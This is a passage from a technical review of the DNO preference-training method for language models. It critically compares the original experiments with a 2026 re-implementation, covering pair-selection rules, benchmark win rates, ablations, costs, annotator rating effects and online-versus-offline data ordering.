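Like SPIN, DNO-Restrictive always treats the teacher's response as the winner, but it uses a pair only if the annotator confirms the win. This change added 5.4 LC points and 3.1 raw points. Ratings from the DNO-Restrictive run show how often SPIN's automatic labels would have been wrong. In the first batch, an average of 0.49 of the student's five responses beat the teacher's, so SPIN would have mislabelled about 10% of the pairs. By the third batch, the average was 1.31, or 26%. Rosset and colleagues note that the third batch contained only 9,900 pairs that DNO-Restrictive could use, while SPIN would have created about 100,000. Some of the remaining pairs were student wins, but most were ties, narrow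 wins for the teacher, or cases in which the teacher's response was too poor to serve as a good example.

Unlike DNO-Restrictive, DNO-Prct allows student responses to win against the teacher's. This change raised the raw score by 5.8 points but the length-controlled (LC) score by only 1.0. The raw gap is almost three standard errors if the two evaluations are independent, but DNO-Prct also produced longer responses, which could account for much of it. The LC gap is small for a test of 805 prompts, and the tables give only one result per method. After the correction for length, the experiment therefore gives little support to Rosset and colleagues' conclusion that it is "imperative" to let the student learn from its wins over the teacher.

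DNO-Prct differs from the other run by adding pairs of two student responses as well as the student's wins over the teacher. In the first two batches, the pairs of two student responses far outnumbered those wins. A variant that added only one of these two types of pair could separate their effects, but Rosset and colleagues did not run one.

They do report the number of pairs of each type, along with the average ratings:

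| Batch and run | Average rating, student / teacher | Prompts where the best student response beat the teacher's | Teacher over student | Student over teacher | Student over student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, DNO-Restrictive | 3.46 / 4.99 | 15.9% | 42,400 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, DNO-Prct | 3.46 / 4.99 | 15.9% | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 |
| 2, DNO-Restrictive | 4.86 / 4.77 | 34.2% | 17,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, DNO-Prct | 4.61 / 4.62 | 34.6% | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 |
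| 3, DNO-Restrictive | 5.21 / 4.87 | 35.0% | 9,900 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, DNO-Prct | 5.25 / 4.59 | 43.6% | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 |

Both runs began with the same model, and their first batches have identical ratings, but DNO-Restrictive took 42,400 teacher wins from its first batch and DNO-Prct took 30,700. The runs must therefore have used different filters, which the paper does not mention. This is another reason not to attribute the whole difference between the runs to student wins.

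### What the pair counts mean

In DNO-Prct, the number of pairs in which the student beat the teacher rose from 4,200 in the first batch to 32,400 in the third, where they made up 64% of the new pairs. Rosset and colleagues present these pairs as the crucial signal that SPIN and DNO-Restrictive lack. The 64% excludes pairs from earlier iterations, although the paper describes it as a share of the training data. If look-back filled its quota, these pairs made up about 41% of the third iteration's training set.

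The 32,400 pairs also come from a minority of the prompts. In the third batch, the best student response beat the teacher's on 43.6% of prompts, or about 8,600. Across all prompts, an average of 1.90 of the five student responses beat the teacher's. If the column headings mean what they appear to mean, about 4.4 of the five won wherever any did, so the student usually won with nearly all its responses or with none. This suggests that the result depended less on which student samples were good than on the prompt or on a low rating for the teacher's single response, which can produce five student wins.

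The filter adds to the imbalance because a student response needs only a one-point lead to win a pair, while a teacher response needs two points. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* gives this as a reason to be cautious about its own pair counts.

The number of pairs made of two student responses fell from 62,900 in the second batch to 10,900 in the third. Five responses make ten possible pairs per prompt, so about 32% of these pairs passed the filter in the second batch and 5.5% in the third. By then the average student rating was 5.25 out of 6. A one-point gap was enough to pass the filter, so the annotator must have given most of the student's responses to the same prompt equal ratings. With ratings this close to the maximum, it was hard to distinguish the student's better answers from its worse ones using the rubric. Rosset and colleagues observe that the number of new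 pairs tends to fall as the policy improves, but say they have too little data to relate this to quality.

The table also helps explain why the teacher's average rating fell over the DNO-Prct run. The two runs appear to have used the same three sets of prompts in the same order, since the number of prompts in each batch matches. In the third batch, the annotator gave the same teacher responses an average of 4.87 next to the DNO-Restrictive student's answers and 4.59 next to the DNO-Prct student's, a difference that harder prompts can't explain. The annotator's rating of a response seems to depend on what else is in the request, so some of the student's wins over the teacher may come from the comparison format.

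The ratings also conflict with the benchmark results. In the third batch, the student's average rating was 0.66 points above the teacher's, but after one more round of training the student won only 24.97% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo. The two tests use different prompts, and rating an answer against a rubric is not the same task as choosing between two answers. The student's wins in the training data therefore do not show that it had overtaken its teacher.

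### The six-iteration run

For the larger run, Rosset and colleagues collected about 600,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and several other public datasets, including UltraChat, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics questions. They used only the prompts and had GPT-4-Turbo answer all of them. Each of the six iterations had its own 100,000 prompts. The starting model was again Orca-2.5 after one epoch of training.

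| Policy | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5, epoch 1 (start) | 10.76 | 6.99 | 6.88 |
| Orca-2.5, epoch 3 (not used) | 15.90 | 8.17 | 7.13 |
| Iteration 1 | 8.96 | 10.67 | 6.53 |
| Iteration 2 | 14.61 | 16.94 | 7.42 |
| Iteration 3 | 21.81 | 26.74 | 7.21 |
| Iteration 4 | 22.93 | 29.08 | 7.24 |
| Iteration 5 | 32.06 | 34.98 | 6.75 |
| Iteration 6 | 33.05 | 34.38 | 6.97 |

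The paper's abstract describes this as a gain of 26 points, from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is the starting model's raw win rate and the 33% is the final model's LC win rate. Measured consistently, the gain is 22.3 points in LC win rate (10.76% to 33.05%) and 27.4 points in raw win rate (6.99% to 34.38%). Compared with the best checkpoint of ordinary fine-tuning, epoch 3, the LC gain is 17.2 points.

These are still large gains. At the time, Rosset and colleagues could claim the best AlpacaEval 2.0 result of any 7-billion-parameter model, ahead of much larger models such as Mistral Large and of GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4. But with a win rate of 34%, the student lost about two thirds of its comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo.

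Others soon passed 33% with newer starting models. Zhang and colleagues reported an LC win rate of 42.6% for INPO, with a student based on Llama 3 8B. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* cites 44.7% for Llama 3 8B Instruct after training with SimPO, a relative of DPO. SimPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so a high score on this benchmark does not require DNO's repeated sampling. These scores don't show which method is better, because the starting models also differ.

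### More prompts or more iterations

Rosset and colleagues conclude that DNO "scales with more data". Their larger run had about five times as many prompts per iteration as the smaller one and twice as many iterations. The two runs can be compared after three iterations, when the larger run had an LC win rate of 21.81% and the smaller one 22.59%. Their raw win rates were 26.74% and 24.97%, respectively. The extra prompts per iteration therefore made almost no difference to the LC win rate, although the mix of prompts also changed.

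The gain over the smaller run came after the third iteration. Rosset and colleagues suspect that the number of iterations matters more than the number of samples in each, and that equal-sized iterations may not be best. They did not test either idea thoroughly. Their results fit the first, but the smaller run stopped after three iterations, so we don't know how much it would have improved with more.

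The progress was also uneven. The LC win rate fell by 1.8 points in the first iteration, to 8.96%, although the raw win rate rose. Over the next five iterations, the LC win rate rose by 5.7, 7.2, 1.1, 9.1 and 1.0 points, so most of the gain after the third iteration came in the fifth. The raw win rate fell by 0.6 points in the sixth, which is within the noise.

In his 2024 talk, Rosset said that the results "do not saturate" and that more training brought further improvement. The last iteration added little, but the fourth also added little and was followed by a large jump. Six data points are too few to show whether improvement had stopped or only paused. Rosset also said that the algorithm is guaranteed to approach the Nash equilibrium monotonically, but the proofs establish only that each exact update beats the previous policy.

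The run was expensive. For each iteration, Rosset and colleagues list these costs:

- Sampling five responses to each of 100,000 prompts took 18 to 24 hours on 80 A100 GPUs and cost about $6,000.
- Rating took about 450 million input tokens and 60 million output tokens from GPT-4, or roughly 4,500 and 600 per prompt. It cost about $34,000.
- Training took 12 to 24 hours on 16 A100 GPUs. At the price per GPU-hour implied by the sampling cost, that would be between $600 and $1,600.

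Over six iterations, sampling and rating alone cost about $240,000, excluding the cost of GPT-4-Turbo's 600,000 answers. Each iteration builds on the responses of the last policy, so an error in the ratings affects every later iteration. Rosset and colleagues write that the only remedy is to go back to the iteration that introduced the error and pay for the rest again.

### MT-Bench did not follow

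In the larger run, the LC win rate tripled over six iterations, but the MT-Bench score rose only from 6.88 to 6.97, with a peak of 7.42 after the second iteration. The final score was below both the 7.13 that Orca-2.5 reached after two more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning and the 7.48 of the smaller DNO-Prct run.

The average scores combine opposite changes in the two turns of each conversation. In the larger run, the first-turn score fell from 7.72 to 7.28 and the second-turn score rose from 6.02 to 6.65. In the smaller run, the first-turn score fell slightly, from 7.72 to 7.62, and the second-turn score rose by much more, from 6.02 to 7.35. The first-turn declines are surprising because AlpacaEval also tests the model's answer to a single prompt.

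Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts. They also point out that it takes the judge's uncertainty into account, while the MT-Bench judge has no definition of what each score means. These are fair reasons to ignore a change of a tenth of a point, but they do not fully explain why the MT-Bench score stayed the same when the win rate tripled. In the smaller comparison, offline DPO, SPIN and both DNO variants gained 0.5 to 0.7 points on the same 80 questions. AlpacaEval is also closer to the training signal. In both, GPT-4-Turbo compares the student's answer with one of its own, so a student could improve at that comparison without becoming much better at anything else.

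### Reasoning tests

Rosset and colleagues also ran the smaller experiment's models on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They did not train for these tests but expected no decline. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Test | Start | DNO-Prct, iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | SPIN, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science questions) | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.663 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
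| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.635 | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.542 | 0.448 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 0.818 | 0.834 | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.622 | 0.623 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.489 | 0.568 | 0.580 | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 0.738 | 0.755 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.759 |
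| Average | 0.652 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.660 |

The average rose a little, but the score on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, fell in every iteration, from 0.635 to 0.542 overall. Most of the drop came in the first iteration. GSM8K has over a thousand test problems, so a drop of 9.3 points is too large to be chance. Rosset and colleagues contrast the gains on ARC and HellaSwag with the declines of the Self-Rewarding LM, but do not discuss GSM8K.

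They caution that most of the leaderboard's tests check which multiple-choice option the model finds most probable, which is unlike anything in the training. That does not explain the decline on GSM8K, where a model has to write out its solution. The student may have become worse at arithmetic, or its new style of answer may have suited the test's automatic marking less well, and the data don't show which. SPIN lost twice as much, 18.7 points, which suggests that imitating the teacher and rejecting the student's own answers was especially harmful to the skill. The larger run included MetaMathQA's mathematics questions, which might have prevented the decline, but the paper gives no leaderboard scores for that run.

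The largest gain is on TruthfulQA, but the student may have trained on questions from that test. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* reports that some of UltraFeedback's prompts come from TruthfulQA, and Rosset and colleagues do not report checking for overlap. The average of the other five tests rises by only about half a point over the three iterations.

### Sample answers

The paper also includes the student's answers to three questions at different stages of training. Asked when the earth will run out of fresh water, the starting model replied briefly that it will not. After the first iteration, the student wrote a long answer that ended with two references and four notes about its own limitations. After the third, it wrote four paragraphs that corrected the premise and discussed access to water. Asked what led to the First World War, the starting model gave the assassination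 of 1914 as the trigger but named neither the assassin nor the alliances. At the end of the larger run, the student gave the same trigger and named the assassin, both alliances and the date the war began.

The third question asked for a data structure that can check whether a web address exists and, if not, find its closest prefix. The starting model's answer used a suitable structure, a tree of characters, but wrongly stated that a lookup always takes constant time. Rosset and colleagues praise the final answer for its clarity and for avoiding this error, although it lists the same step twice in a row. The second iteration's answer includes a program that cannot return the closest prefix, because its search moves from the last matching character towards longer addresses instead of back towards the start.

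## The independent re-implementation of 2026

Rosset and colleagues ran DNO-Prct on one starting model with one proprietary annotator, so their gains might have depended on that combination or on details of their code. In November 2026 Austin Tsai and four colleagues at Synopsys published *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They had rebuilt the recipe from its 2024 description and run it on two other models in the second half of 2024. They knew of no earlier independent re-implementation and had found no public code.

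### Design

The two students were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. Both were finished assistants, whereas Rosset and colleagues started from a checkpoint one epoch into fine-tuning. GPT-4o, the teacher, answered each of the 63,967 prompts in UltraFeedback once, and the group divided the prompts into three sets, one per iteration. Each iteration followed the original recipe, with the narrower margin exception described earlier. The group also requested only scores in the rating step, without the short justifications used in the original.

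To save memory, the group trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. After each iteration, they merged the matrices into the weights. Switching the matrices off during training therefore gives the reference policy π_t without a second copy of the model.

The group tried two optimizer learning rates in the first iteration of each run and kept the better one, usually 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the usual rate in the original experiments. The two rates gave win rates 5 to 10 points apart. The group concede that their results are somewhat optimistic if they chose the rate on the benchmark they report.

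The re-implementers evaluated their students on AlpacaEval 2.0, but with a different judge and different opponents from the public leaderboard's. GPT-4o was the judge, and the opponents were GPT-4o itself and GPT-4-0613, an older GPT-4. The win rates therefore can't be compared with the original paper's 33%. GPT-4o was also the teacher and annotator, so the evaluation may favour students that have learned to write like it.

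The group trained each configuration once. The standard error of a raw win rate is at most 1.9 points, so a gap of up to about five points between two models could be due to chance, even before counting variation between training runs.

### Results for Llama

| Model | LC win rate against GPT-4o (%) | Raw win rate against GPT-4o (%) | LC win rate against GPT-4-0613 (%) | Raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 (%) |
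|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (start) | 31.71 | 35.51 | 49.64 | 62.19 |
| DNO-Prct, iteration 1 | 39.01 | 43.04 | 61.44 | 68.45 |
| DNO-Prct, iteration 2 | 41.57 | 44.66 | 64.87 | 71.37 |
| DNO-Prct, iteration 3 | 45.32 | 48.26 | 70.18 | 74.60 |
| Offline DPO, 3 epochs | 37.02 | 37.58 | 66.40 | 54.12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 3 epochs | 33.73 | 35.47 | 50.86 | 63.35 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10 epochs | 24.01 | 23.98 | 39.64 | 49.88 |
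| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.40 | 39.94 | 55.23 | 67.64 |

All four win rates rose in every iteration. The LC win rate against GPT-4o rose by 13.6 points, and more than half of that gain came in the first iteration. The final model won 388 of its 805 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, a result statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

It also scored above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on every measure. The gap in raw win rate against GPT-4o is 8.3 points, over three standard errors. This does not show that the small model is better in general, because the group never compared the two directly and only the small one had trained on GPT-4o's ratings. Such a result does not require DNO either. As the Synopsys group point out, the SimPO-trained Llama 3 8B model (44.7%) also scored above the Llama 3 70B model (34.4%) on the public leaderboard.

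Offline DPO was the strongest baseline, and its LC win rate against GPT-4-0613 was higher than DNO-Prct's after one or two iterations. That LC win rate is odd because it was almost 17 points above the untrained student's, while DPO's raw win rate, 54.1%, was eight points below the student's. The two models' responses had nearly the same average length, about 2,200 characters, but the length correction raised DPO's score by 12 points and lowered the student's by 13. The correction depends on how length relates to winning across a model's responses, so two models with the same average length can get very different adjustments.

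The other baselines are weak. Supervised fine-tuning used the top-rated responses in UltraFeedback, which came from models released in 2023 or earlier, and the group suspect that many were worse than what Llama could already write. That would explain why ten epochs left the model well below its starting point. The group also tried SPPO (a self-play method) and online DPO with the same two learning rates, but both ended below the untrained student, and the group draw no conclusions about them.

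The Synopsys group ran only AlpacaEval, and another test might also rank the methods differently. In *SGDPO* (2025), offline DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the same Llama model's MT-Bench score from 7.97 to 7.82.

### Results for Mistral

| Model | LC win rate against GPT-4o (%) | Raw win rate against GPT-4o (%) | LC win rate against GPT-4-0613 (%) | Raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
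| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 (start) | 6.77 | 5.47 | 18.40 | 18.66 |
| DNO-Prct, iteration 1 | 9.94 | 10.64 | 33.62 | 35.12 |
| DNO-Prct, iteration 2 | 13.62 | 13.45 | 38.67 | 40.17 |
| DNO-Prct, iteration 3 | 18.44 | 18.53 | 38.20 | 37.85 |
| Offline DPO, 3 epochs | 7.05 | 5.85 | 23.27 | 24.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 3 epochs | 5.37 | 4.98 | 14.76 | 15.69 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct v0.1 | 23.09 | 18.76 | 41.78 | 50.68 |

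Mistral's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o nearly tripled, from 6.8% to 18.4%, while offline DPO barely changed it. Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from the same company, still beat the trained Mistral model on all four measures, by 0.2 to 12.8 points.

In the third iteration, both win rates fell slightly against GPT-4-0613 but kept rising against GPT-4o. The changes are small enough to be noise. The group also suggests, without having tested it, that GPT-4o's responses shift the student's style towards GPT-4o's, which the judge may value differently depending on the opponent. By the third iteration, Mistral's answers were more than five times as long as at the start.

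### Replacing GPT-4o as the annotator

Using a proprietary model to rate every response is expensive, and the results are hard to reproduce once that model is withdrawn. The group therefore repeated the training with open-weight annotators but kept GPT-4o as the judge. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated the Llama student's responses, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, rated the Mistral student's.

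| Student and annotator | LC win rate against GPT-4o (%) | Raw win rate against GPT-4o (%) | LC win rate against GPT-4-0613 (%) | Raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GPT-4o | 45.32 | 48.26 | 70.18 | 74.60 |
| Llama, Llama 3.1 70B | 40.13 | 47.45 | 58.91 | 71.80 |
| Mistral, GPT-4o | 18.44 | 18.53 | 38.20 | 37.85 |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 2 | 16.30 | 17.81 | 38.71 | 39.09 |

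Against GPT-4o, the Llama student kept 62% of its gain in length-controlled (LC) win rate and the Mistral student kept 82%. Both kept about 94% of their gain in raw win rate. Against GPT-4-0613, the Llama student kept only 45% of its LC gain, while the Mistral student did as well as it had with GPT-4o's ratings. The loss for Llama could mean that GPT-4o rates more accurately, or that the judge gives higher scores to students trained on its own ratings. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

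The Llama student also scored higher than its annotator, the 70B model, on three of the four measures. This is possible because the annotator only has to recognise good answers, and the student can learn to write its best answers more often than the annotator writes its own best answers.

Mistral's progress was less regular. Its LC win rate against GPT-4o was 16.4% after the first iteration, 14.3% after the second and 16.3% after the third, so the later iterations did not improve on the first. Mistral Large formatted its ratings less consistently than the other two annotators, and the group discarded ratings they couldn't parse. They did not count how many prompts they lost this way.

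The group did not record which model wrote the teacher responses in these runs. If GPT-4o wrote them, the students still trained on GPT-4o's text, and the experiment replaced only the ratings. The group therefore claims only that the rating step works without a proprietary model.

### Supervised fine-tuning before DNO

The group also tried the conventional order, in which supervised fine-tuning comes first. They started DNO-Prct from a checkpoint fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's top-rated responses.

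For Llama, fine-tuning first made little difference to the LC win rate. The two-stage run reached 44.9% against GPT-4o, compared with 45.3% for the main run. The effect on the raw win rate depends on which run serves as the reference. The two-stage model's raw win rate was 45.1%, three points below the main run's. But the group had trained it in the configuration they used for their ablations, the experiments that remove one part of the recipe at a time. It was three points better than the full recipe without the extra stage in that configuration, which had a raw win rate of 41.8%.

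For Mistral, the two-stage run was worse on all four measures, with an LC win rate against GPT-4o of 12.6% instead of 18.4%. A plausible cause is that fine-tuning had already lowered Mistral's scores before DNO-Prct began, but the group did not try another fine-tuned starting point. The group also did no ablation run on Mistral to serve as a matched reference.

### The teacher's response and the choice of pairs

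For the ablations, the group used Llama with GPT-4o as annotator and trained for three iterations. The following runs changed the teacher's part in the recipe:

| Run | LC win rate against GPT-4o (%) | Raw win rate against GPT-4o (%) | LC win rate against GPT-4-0613 (%) | Raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 43.90 | 41.77 | 69.46 | 64.21 | 5,324 |
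| No teacher response | 36.97 | 40.91 | 55.36 | 66.15 | 2,648 |
| Teacher always the winner | 35.17 | 41.99 | 50.30 | 66.81 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs the teacher wins | 37.98 | 38.62 | 60.16 | 60.51 | 4,802 |

Removing the teacher's response lowered the LC win rate against GPT-4o by 6.9 points. Without it, the student trained only on pairs of its own responses and still finished 5.3 points above the untrained model. Always treating the teacher's response as the winner, as in SPIN, lowered the win rate by 8.7 points. Using only pairs in which the annotator confirmed the teacher's win, as in DNO-Restrictive, lowered it by 5.9 points. Against GPT-4-0613, the drops were between 9 and 19 points.

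The three pair rules rank in the same order as in the LC results of the original experiments, with the full rule best, but the gains between them differ in size. Rosset and colleagues found a gain of 5.4 points from checking the teacher's wins and only 1.0 from also letting student responses win. In the re-implementation the gains were 2.8 and 5.9 points, so letting student responses win contributed more.

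The raw win rates, however, give no evidence that the teacher's response helps. Against GPT-4o, the three changes moved the raw rate by −0.9, +0.2 and −3.2 points, all within the noise. Against GPT-4-0613, two of the three reduced recipes had higher raw win rates than the full recipe.

Nearly all of the apparent benefit therefore comes from the length correction, which had an unexpected effect here. It should normally lower the score of a model with long answers, but it raised the full recipe's win rate against GPT-4o by 2.1 points, even though that recipe produced the longest answers in the table. It lowered the win rate of the model without teacher responses by 3.9 points. One possible reason is that some very long answers lose, so the regression estimates that length reduces the chance of winning and compensates for it. The Synopsys group notes that it has not validated the correction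 for responses this long.

The LC win rate looks more repeatable than the raw win rate. Two runs of the full recipe, the main one and the ablation reference, differed by only 1.4 points in LC win rate against GPT-4o but by 6.5 points in raw win rate. Against GPT-4-0613 the raw difference was 10.4 points, more than any of the ablations produced. But the margin sweep's two-point run, which used other scripts, scored only 37.7%, about the same as the recipes with parts removed. Changing scripts appears to lower the score as much as removing the teacher's response does, so single runs cannot settle how much the teacher contributes.

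### How many responses to sample

The group also varied the number of responses the student wrote for each prompt:

| Responses per prompt | LC win rate against GPT-4o (%) | Raw win rate against GPT-4o (%) | Selected pairs | Pairs of two student responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.90 | 39.68 | 6,733 | 0 |
| 3 | 45.96 | 41.37 | 28,346 | 7,793 |
| 5 | 43.90 | 41.77 | 68,524 | 33,379 |
| 7 | 44.15 | 38.75 | 68,819 | 45,614 |

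The LC win rates are within 2.1 points of each other and show no trend. The run with one response per prompt had a tenth as many pairs as the run with five, and therefore far fewer updates, but it scored one point higher.

With one student response and one teacher response per prompt, every comparison is between the student and the teacher. DNO's win-rate reward is supposed to measure how a response fares against other samples from the current policy, and these data contain no such comparisons. If the result holds up, the gain on this benchmark does not depend on estimating that reward. A developer could also generate a fifth as many student responses and send the annotator two responses per prompt instead of six.

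The one-response run also shows how much the results depend on the length correction. Its answers averaged 3,251 characters, almost the same as in the run where the teacher always won (3,207). Its raw win rate against GPT-4o was slightly lower than that run's, but its LC win rate was almost ten points higher.

### Ratings of the student and the teacher

GPT-4o's ratings of the training responses show how the student developed over the main runs. Each row in the table describes responses that the student wrote at the start of the iteration, so the first row is the untrained model:

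| Iteration | Llama: average rating, teacher / student | Llama: pairs a student response wins | Mistral: average rating, teacher / student | Mistral: pairs a student response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.86 / 3.28 | 48.8% | 5.03 / 3.48 | 33.5% |
| 2 | 4.42 / 4.43 | 66.4% | 4.63 / 3.93 | 59.8% |
| 3 | 4.26 / 4.52 | 71.7% | 4.66 / 4.13 | 77.0% |

Both students improved. Llama caught up with the teacher by the second iteration, and in the third its responses beat the teacher's in 7,602 pairs and lost in 6,057. The selection rule inflates the student's wins, as it did in the original run.

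The ratings are not comparable across models. The untrained Mistral got a higher average rating than the untrained Llama, although Llama won over six times as many AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4o. The rubric gives points for concise answers, which may have helped Mistral, whose first responses averaged only about 800 characters.

The teacher's average rating fell from 4.86 to 4.26 in the Llama run and from 5.03 to 4.66 in the Mistral run, even though its responses never changed. Rosset and colleagues saw the same decline with GPT-4-Turbo. The later prompts may have been harder, or the annotator may rate each response relative to the others in the request. The Synopsys group say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

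The original experiments already suggested that ratings were relative, because what appear to be the same teacher responses got different average ratings beside different students' answers. In the re-implementation, the teacher's rating was lower beside Llama's responses than beside Mistral's in every iteration, and the gap grew from 0.17 to 0.40 points as Llama pulled ahead. This comparison is imperfect because the teacher responses in the two runs were not identical. In the second iteration, they averaged 1,122 characters in one run and 1,253 in the other.

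Language models are known to judge an item differently depending on what else is in the request. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small open-weight models judge 2,000 items in batches of 25. Shuffling the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on two tasks, detecting harmful comments and grading short answers. Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6% to 15% of their decisions.

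Xie and Alanwar also edited requests midway to find out where the effect came from. Replacing the scores that the model had already written changed its later decisions, and so did replacing the texts of the other items. Both the earlier scores and the earlier texts could have affected the teacher's rating in the re-implementation, because GPT-4o always rated the teacher's response last, after reading five student responses and writing a score for each. But Xie and Alanwar's items were unrelated to each other, and their judges were much smaller than GPT-4o. Their experiments make such an effect plausible but don't show that it lowered the teacher's ratings by half a point.

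If the ratings are relative, they also affect the training data. A teacher response that drops from 5 to 4 can no longer win a pair, and it can lose to a student response rated 5. Part of the growth in student wins would then come from lower teacher ratings rather than better student answers. Rating the same teacher responses again, on their own or beside the first iteration's responses, would easily test this, but neither group reports doing so.

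### What the two studies cost

The re-implementation needed roughly two GPT-4o requests per prompt, one for the teacher's answer and one for the ratings. That makes about 128,000 for the three iterations, close to the 126,000 the group recorded. The whole run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs. The table compares one iteration with one iteration of the original six-iteration run:

| Per iteration | Re-implementation | Original large run |
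|---|---|---|
| Prompts | about 21,300 | about 100,000 |
| Sampling five responses | 3–4 hours on 4 GPUs | 18–24 hours on 80 GPUs (about $6,000) |
| Rating | 5–6 hours, or about 2 with parallel requests | about $34,000 |
| Training | 6–8 hours on 4 GPUs | 12–24 hours on 16 GPUs |
| Total GPU-hours | 36–48 | about 1,600–2,300 |

The original run used about ten times as many GPU-hours per prompt as the re-implementation. Most of the difference is in sampling, which took about 25 times as much GPU time per prompt in the original. This may be partly because the Synopsys group generated its responses with vLLM, a program designed for fast text generation. Training took the fewest GPU-hours of any stage in the original run, but about twice as many as sampling in the re-implementation.

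The Synopsys group reports no prices. In the original run, rating cost about 34 cents per prompt. At that price, rating all 63,967 prompts would have cost about $22,000. Using an annotator with public weights avoids that charge, but the developer then has to run a model with at least 70 billion parameters.

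## Experiments on how often to resample

In each iteration of DNO-Prct, the policy answers a set of prompts once and then trains on those answers. Judging by its pair counts, the original three-iteration run made 950 to 1,900 updates before sampling again. Each new iteration also resets the reference to the current policy and carries over some old pairs. This schedule is slow because each iteration must wait for the previous one to finish, so a developer would want to know whether it improves the result. Each of the two DNO studies tested one part of the schedule. Better-controlled experiments on related methods measured the effect of resampling itself.

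### Training on all the pairs at once

Rosset and colleagues ran three iterations of DNO-Prct and collected all the training pairs. They then shuffled the pairs and trained the starting model on them for one epoch. They call this run DNO-Lookahead because the starting model trains on pairs that it would otherwise have reached only after one or two rounds of training. This training is offline, although its data come from an iterative method.

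| Method | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | MT-Bench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, 4 epochs | 19.49 | 18.22 | 7.69 | 7.08 | 7.38 |
| DNO-Lookahead, 1 epoch | 18.58 | 18.28 | 8.09 | 7.32 | 7.70 |
| DNO-Prct, 3 iterations | 22.59 | 24.97 | 7.62 | 7.35 | 7.48 |

The raw win rate fell by 6.7 points, more than three standard errors if the two evaluations are independent. (The lower figure is 18.18 in the paper's text and 18.28 in its table.) The LC win rate fell by 4.0 points. On AlpacaEval the look-ahead run did no better than offline DPO on other models' responses, even though its pairs came from the student and its teacher.

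The MT-Bench score rose, which Rosset and colleagues found more surprising than the drop in win rate. The whole gain came from the first turn, where the look-ahead model scored 8.09 and the starting model 7.72. The run with the lowest LC win rate of the three had the highest MT-Bench score, so the experiment favours the iterative schedule on LC win rate but not on MT-Bench.

The look-ahead run also changed more than the order of the data. DNO-Prct resets its reference model twice during three iterations, while an offline run would normally keep the starting model as its reference throughout. If the pool contained each pair once, the look-ahead run made about 3,300 updates, whereas look-back could have brought the iterative run to 4,300. The experiment cannot separate the effect of data order from the effects of the reference model and any difference in the number of updates.

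### Why the order of the data matters

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a cleaner version of this experiment in the same year, reported in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used IPO, a method related to DPO that has a squared loss, and kept the reference fixed in every run. The online version drew new responses from the policy at every update, and the offline version trained on a fixed dataset. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges, both to label the original dataset and to evaluate the trained policies, most of which had 770 million parameters. The online runs took their labels from a smaller preference model trained on the same dataset, so they had no additional human judgements to learn from.

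Training can push any policy too far from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four tasks (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena prompts). They searched over settings for the offline method but hardly tuned the online one, which favoured the offline method.

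They then saved every pair from an online run. Training the starting model on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run exactly, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware. Policies trained on the pairs in random order did little better than those trained on the original dataset, except on the Chatbot Arena task, where they came close to the online result. Since the pairs and the reference were the same, the order must have caused the difference.

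A likely reason is that pairs from the end of an online run compare responses that the starting model would rarely write, so changing the odds between them has little effect on what it does write. Consistent with this explanation, another experiment found that offline training on responses from the finished online policy barely improved the starting model, even though those responses were much better than the originals. Datasets in which at least one response of each pair came from the starting model worked better. Theorem 1 favours samples close to the current policy for a similar reason.

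The failure on high-quality data may conflict less with existing theory than Tang and colleagues suggest. They present it as a case that the theory cannot predict. In theory, offline IPO finds the policy that maximizes its win rate against the policy that generated the data, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The resulting policy must do at least as well as the starting model on this combined measure, but it need not beat the policy that generated the data.

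Online and offline training also taught different skills. Tang and colleagues used each policy as a classifier by checking which response in a pair had gained more probability since the start of training. Offline policies picked the preferred response in the original dataset 60–70% of the time, while online policies did no better than guessing but wrote better answers. Offline training lowered the probability of the preferred responses, but lowered that of the rejected ones more. A policy can therefore satisfy the contrastive loss on a fixed dataset without becoming more likely to write good answers.

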